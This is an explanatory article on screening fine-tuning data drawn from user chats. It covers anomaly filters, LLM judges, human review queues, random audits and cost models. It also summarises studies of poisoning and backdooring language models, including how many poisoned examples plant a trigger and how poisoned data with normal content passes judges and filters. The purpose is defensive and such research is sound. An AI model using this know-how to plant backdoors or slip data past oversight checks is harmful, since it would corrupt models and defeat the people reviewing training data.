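Some filters look for unusual examples rather than poor ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested such filters on poisoned data that makes a model reveal other users' training questions. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 ordinary ones, an outsider could recover 8.8% of those questions almost word for word from one model, up from 2.4%. When the attacker wrote only the prompts and a chatbot wrote the answers, as in a company's chat logs, 100 poisoned examples raised the share to only 3.5%.

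The filter test used 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics. It covered ten filter settings. Nine came from applying each of three programs that detect unusual text to the questions, the answers, and both together. The tenth was an LLM judge that checked relevance, safety and privacy, among other things.

They summarised each result with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

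$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A filter that rejected all 5,140 examples would have perfect recall but precision under 2%, so its F1 would be only 0.038.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector, answers only | 36.9% | 38.8% | 0.378 |
| Same detector, questions and answers | 13.6% | 14.3% | 0.139 |
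| LLM judge | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.024 |
| Five settings that found no poisoned examples | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejecting everything (for comparison) | 1.9% | 100% | 0.038 |

The other two settings did no better than rejecting everything. The LLM judge did no better than rejecting examples at random, since 1.9% of all examples were poisoned, compared with 1.7% of those it rejected. It checked for visible faults, but the poisoned examples contained normal mathematics and nothing harmful.

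Even the best detector would leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in the training set, more than the 50 that had been enough to increase leakage. Furukawa and Oprea did not train a model on the filtered data, so they did not measure how much the filter would have helped.

The test also gave the detectors an advantage, because each was set to flag 2% of the examples, about the true share of poisoned ones. A company wouldn't know the true share in its own data, which might be much lower. If only one example in 1,000 were poisoned, the best detector would reject about 34 good examples for every poisoned one it caught, assuming the same error rates as in this test.

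Li's experiments used mostly small models, as did Furukawa and Oprea's. Furukawa and Oprea also used mixtures with far more planted examples than a company might expect in its logs. Neither study compared the filters with human reviewers. Reviewers might not have done better, since Zeng's inspectors missed most of the poisoned images that had correct labels.

### What scoring does well

A program can remove much of the broken text, automated requests, obvious abuse and answers that ignore the question before anyone has to read them. Most bad data is of this kind and isn't designed to get past a filter. In Li's experiment, discarding the lowest-scoring 30% of examples removed 94 of the 100 overtly harmful ones. Adding a safety classifier could remove more because it detects different signs, though the score and the classifier might miss some of the same examples.

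Scoring can also take little compute. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples selected using either DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, or a simple classifier based on a small model's internal activity. The two methods worked about equally well, and both generally beat random selection. As the researchers added lower-scoring examples, performance first fell and then recovered once there was enough data, so careful selection may matter most when the training set is small.

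Wrongly rejecting good examples also does more harm when the set is small. A company with millions of chats can lose a third of its good examples and still have plenty, as long as the filter doesn't remove almost everything from one subject or group of users. A developer with 50 examples would have too few left after losing 17 good ones, but can read all 50 in an afternoon.

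## Dividing limited human review between the queue and automatic approval

A company with 100,000 examples to check has to choose which ones people review. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 are bad. A program scores every example and approves those above a threshold. It approves 70% of the good examples and 40% of the bad ones, so 69,650 good examples and 200 bad ones enter the training set without anyone reading them.

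The remaining 30,150 examples go to reviewers. Only 300 of these (1%) are bad. People miss more faults when faults are rare, so suppose the reviewers miss 40% of the bad examples and, for simplicity, never reject a good one. Another 120 bad examples then pass, for a total of 320. At 30 seconds per example, the review takes about 251 hours, more than a week's work for six people.

| Arrangement | Bad examples approved unseen | Bad examples reviewers miss | Bad examples in training | Review time |
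|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 500 | 0 | 500 | None |
| Score approves some, people read the rest | 200 | 120 | 320 | 251 hours |
| Same, but bad examples score as well as good ones | 350 | 60 | 410 | 250 hours |
| People read everything | 0 | 200 | 200 | 833 hours |

If bad examples score as well as good ones, as many did in the experiments on quality scores, the program approves 70% of them too, and choosing the queue at random would work equally well. Reviewers spend the same time but catch 90 bad examples instead of 180. A manager who saw only that rejections had fallen might conclude that the data had improved.

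Reading the queue takes 251 hours and catches 180 bad examples, or one every 1.4 hours. Reading the auto-approved examples as well would take another 582 hours and catch 120 more, or about one every five hours, and 200 bad examples would still get through. Reading the queue a second time would be a better use of the extra hours only if the second readers caught at least 43% of the bad examples the first had missed. They might not, since two people often miss the same fault.

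### Auditing what the program approved

In practice, the company doesn't know that 200 bad examples got through. To find out, it can have people read a random sample of the auto-approved ones. If a share p of them is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains no bad example is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Here p is 200 in 69,850, or 0.29%. An audit of 300 examples takes two and a half hours and has a 42% chance of finding no bad examples. Auditing 1,000 takes a little over eight hours and reduces that chance to 6%. These probabilities assume that the auditor recognises every bad example. If she misses 40% of them, as the reviewers do, the chances rise to 60% and 18%, so auditors should spend more time on each example than reviewers spend in the ordinary queue.

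An audit can find no bad examples even when many exist. If it checks 300 examples and finds no bad ones, the true share could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). That would be about 700, which is more bad examples than the whole batch contains. If it checks 1,000 and finds none, the upper limit is 0.3%, or about 210.

Real audits can be much smaller. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes how experts checked a language model's decisions about data from clinical trial documents. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items on which it was least confident, and on all 24 items drawn at random from the rest. The paper estimates that the resulting data is about as accurate as fully manual work, but a sample of 24 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 12%.

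Audits also take reviewers away from the queue. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) measured this trade-off by replaying past online payments with simulated random audits. A program could approve payments in a given score range only if the audits showed, with high confidence, that at most 2% were fraudulent, and people handled the rest.

| Share of payments audited | Share of payments people reviewed in total |
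|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Running few audits produced too little evidence to let the program approve much, but running many used up the time that automation had saved. The best audit rate differed between datasets and depended on how long it took to learn whether a payment was fraudulent.

Old audits also lose value, because the data may have changed since. Deng's rule therefore allows automatic approval only if

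$$U + L \times \text{age} \leq \text{limit}$$

U is the highest error rate compatible with the audits, age is how old the audits are on average, and L is how fast the error rate might be rising. The program handled 84.4% of payments when Deng assumed a constant fraud rate, but only 5.4% when the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Past audits can't show how fast the rate is rising now, so someone has to choose L. A company that trains on chats has good reason to choose a high L after a product launch or a burst of press coverage, which brought BlenderBot 3 far more hostile users than its trial had.

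A 2% limit would also be too loose for the invented batch, in which only 0.5% of examples are bad before any checking. When Deng lowered the limit to 0.1%, the program could not approve any of these payments automatically.

### When checking is worth the delay

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to work out when a person should check an AI's output. The same reasoning applies to a training example. Suppose it has a probability π of being bad, and r hours of checking reduce the risk that a fault gets through to πe^(−κr), where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds faults. If an hour of her time costs θ and a fault that gets through costs K, the total expected cost is

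$$\theta r + K\pi e^{-\kappa r}$$

Checking is worthwhile only if π is above a threshold, and above it the best checking time grows with the risk:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}, \qquad r^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{\kappa K \pi}{\theta}$$

In the invented batch, reviewers catch 60% of bad examples in 30 seconds, which makes κ about 110 per hour. Suppose an hour of review costs 40 dollars and each bad example that gets through costs 100 dollars. An example is then worth checking if its risk of being bad is above 0.36%. The average example in the queue has a risk of 1%, and the best time to spend on it is about 33 seconds. The average auto-approved example has a risk of 0.29%, just below the threshold.

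The busier reviewers are, the more an hour spent on one example delays the others. In the model, the average wait depends partly on ρ/(1−ρ), where ρ is the share of available review time that the work takes up. Suppose a new batch that takes 251 hours to review arrives every week. Ten full-time reviewers have 400 hours a week, so ρ/(1−ρ) is 1.7. With seven reviewers, it is 8.7. Six reviewers have only 240 hours, so the backlog grows every week.

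If congestion doubled the cost of an hour to 80 dollars, the best checking time would fall from 33 seconds to 10, and reviewers would miss about 73% of the bad examples instead of 40%. At 120 dollars, the threshold would be 1.09%, and checking an average example in the queue would no longer be worth the cost.

Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which risky outputs become more common. People spend more time reviewing outputs and repairing errors that got through, so the queue gets longer. The minimum risk at which an output gets checked rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers would previously have checked an output with a 20% chance of being wrong, but it now passes without review, even though more outputs need checking.

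Bartolucci and Vivo have not tested this theoretical model on a real team. It also assumes that errors come back to the same people as extra work. A bad training example may instead cause complaints about the fine-tuned AI model months later, so a manager who can see the backlog every day may still badly underestimate K.

Unlike a customer service desk, however, a company choosing training data can drop the examples nobody has had time to read. That wastes some good data, and in a training loop like Composer's, the company must make sure that the model can't benefit from having its examples dropped.

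Someone trying to get bad data through can also exploit a fixed threshold by learning which cases receive little scrutiny and submitting data that resembles them. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest inspecting some cases at random while still giving more attention to risky ones.

### Choosing what people see

Sending people the lowest-scoring examples works well when most of the faulty examples have low scores. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find mistakes in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. In a set of 275 items from one of them, 42.5% of the translations were wrong. Sending people the items the model flagged as doubtful could make the set 90% accurate after they had reviewed fewer than 20% of the items, compared with more than 76% without that guidance.

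Part of that saving must have come from the new translations the model wrote, not just from choosing the right items. Reaching 90% took about 89 corrected translations, but 20% of 275 is only 55. Mistakes were also about 85 times as common as in the invented batch, so it was much easier to fill a queue with them.

Another approach is to score each example with several models and send people the ones the models disagree on. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges marked answers to riddles from different cultures. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, two human markers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. Disagreement between models therefore picks out difficult cases, though these may need more than one reviewer.

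Checking with a second model is less useful for finding mistakes that both models make, and the two judges shared about two thirds of theirs. If a second program repeated two thirds of the first one's mistakes on the invented batch, it would flag only about 67 of the 200 bad examples that the first had approved.

Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

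$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Sending people every item on which the judges disagreed would have meant reading 681 items while still missing those 29 errors. Kohli's items were often ambiguous, so judges would probably disagree less on ordinary data.

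A high confidence score doesn't rule out mistakes that other models share, either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a scoring model's verdicts with those of three LLM judges on 84 cases where the scoring model had been confident and wrong. The judges repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. Some of these may not be real errors, because the people who supplied the correct answers may have disagreed.

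Reviewing random samples of high-scoring examples can reveal mistakes that all the models share, but reviewers find few bad examples per hour this way. A company can improve on a simple random sample by dividing the examples into score bands. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares ways to split an audit between such bands, each of which includes at least one item from every band. The most efficient split for estimating the overall error rate assigns more audits to bands that are large and contain a mixture of right and wrong answers. However, nobody knows how mixed a band is until people have audited some of it.

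A cap on each user's contributions doesn't require anyone to judge the content. If one account had supplied 200 of the 500 bad examples, a cap of 20 per account would remove 180 of them before scoring. Caps are a sensible defence against a single persistent user, but not against someone who opens many accounts.

In the invented batch, the company could move 42 of the 251 review hours to a random audit of 5,000 auto-approved examples. If the auditors recognised every fault, they would find about 14 bad examples on average, or 25 if bad examples scored as well as good ones. That difference is usually large enough to tell whether the score is working. The company would have to leave 5,000 examples in the queue unread. If it picked them at random and dropped them, it would lose about 4,950 good examples, or 5% of the batch, along with 50 bad ones. Losing those good examples seems worthwhile to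 find out whether the score works.

### Google's experts and the examples near the boundary

Google has used expert review to improve the program that does the sorting. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising team trains models to recognise ads that break its rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so experts who read random ads would see very little of it.

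Google first has a language model label a large number of ads as clickbait or harmless. Software then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless one, it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels. These lie near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other. Experts label the pairs. Google uses some of their labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

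Google compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The table shows how well the models agreed with experts on an easier and a harder task, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowdworkers' labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, experts' labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
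| Smaller model, crowdworkers' labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, experts' labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a great deal with only 250 to 450 expert labels. The smaller one only matched its earlier performance, but with far less data. But the experts' labels were also more accurate than the crowdworkers', and about 40% of the experts' examples broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowdworkers'. Google doesn't report training a model on a few hundred expert labels chosen some other way, which it would have needed to do to measure how much the choice of examples contributed.

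The method can also miss a new kind of clickbait if the model confidently labels all of it harmless. None of these ads has a close neighbour labelled clickbait, so the software never forms a pair and the experts never see them. The tests can miss the problem too, because Google draws its test examples from the same pairs. A large enough random sample of ads that the model labels harmless could reveal it.

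A company could use the same method to improve the score used to decide which chats to approve automatically. If the improved score approved 20% of the bad examples in the invented batch instead of 40%, 100 would enter the training data without review, and reviewers would miss 160 of the other 400. The total number of bad examples in the training data would fall from 320 to 260, with almost no extra reading for reviewers.

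### How many bad examples are too many

Whether 320 bad examples are too many depends on what is wrong with them. Even one valid card number may be too many if the model can repeat it. Unrelated mistakes may do little harm because they don't all teach the model the same thing.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested ordinary errors by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10% to 90% were correct. The models did much better once at least half the examples were correct, but most still did worse than GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The paper's abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" harms performance, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The paper therefore can't settle how many ordinary errors are acceptable, and the lowest error rate it tested, 10%, is far above the 0.3% that would remain in the invented batch.

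Researchers have more often studied deliberate poisoning, and they used to describe it by the share of poisoned data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models on sets of 5,000 examples, 0.5% to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour more easily. One test imitated a company that had carelessly collected politically one-sided articles, and the models learned the slant even though no attacker was involved.

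Bowen and colleagues tested no share of poisoned examples below 0.5%, so their results can't show that a smaller share is safe. In the invented batch, bad examples make up only 0.32% of the training set, but there are 320 of them, and the sets Bowen and colleagues tested had at most 100.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their share of the training data. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

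They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. So a company can't rely on a lot of good data to dilute a coordinated attack. If all 500 bad examples in the invented batch taught the same hidden behaviour, the gate would have to stop more than 90% of them, rather than the 36% it does stop, to let through fewer than 50.

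Even 50 examples isn't a safe limit, because the number needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The order of the examples also mattered, and further training on clean data weakened or removed the backdoor in several tests. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviours, and others may take more or fewer examples. Training on users' ratings is also a different method from the one they tested.

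The effect of poisoned examples can also depend on the clean ones around them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. When the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

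Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. If every list comes from Michael, the training data doesn't show whether the change in behaviour goes with his name or with the task. When the data also includes the same task for other people without the change, the name distinguishes the two cases. With 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for this model, while another model needed a few thousand poisoned lists in a smaller set.

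These were small models and specially constructed data, so the numbers don't carry over to a company's chat logs. But Clarke's experiment shows that fine-tuning a test model on a suspicious batch alone can miss poisoned data. The 5,000 poisoned lists would have passed that test, and a company relying on it would have released them for training. To catch the problem, the company would have needed to test a model trained on the full mixture and include Michael's name in the test.
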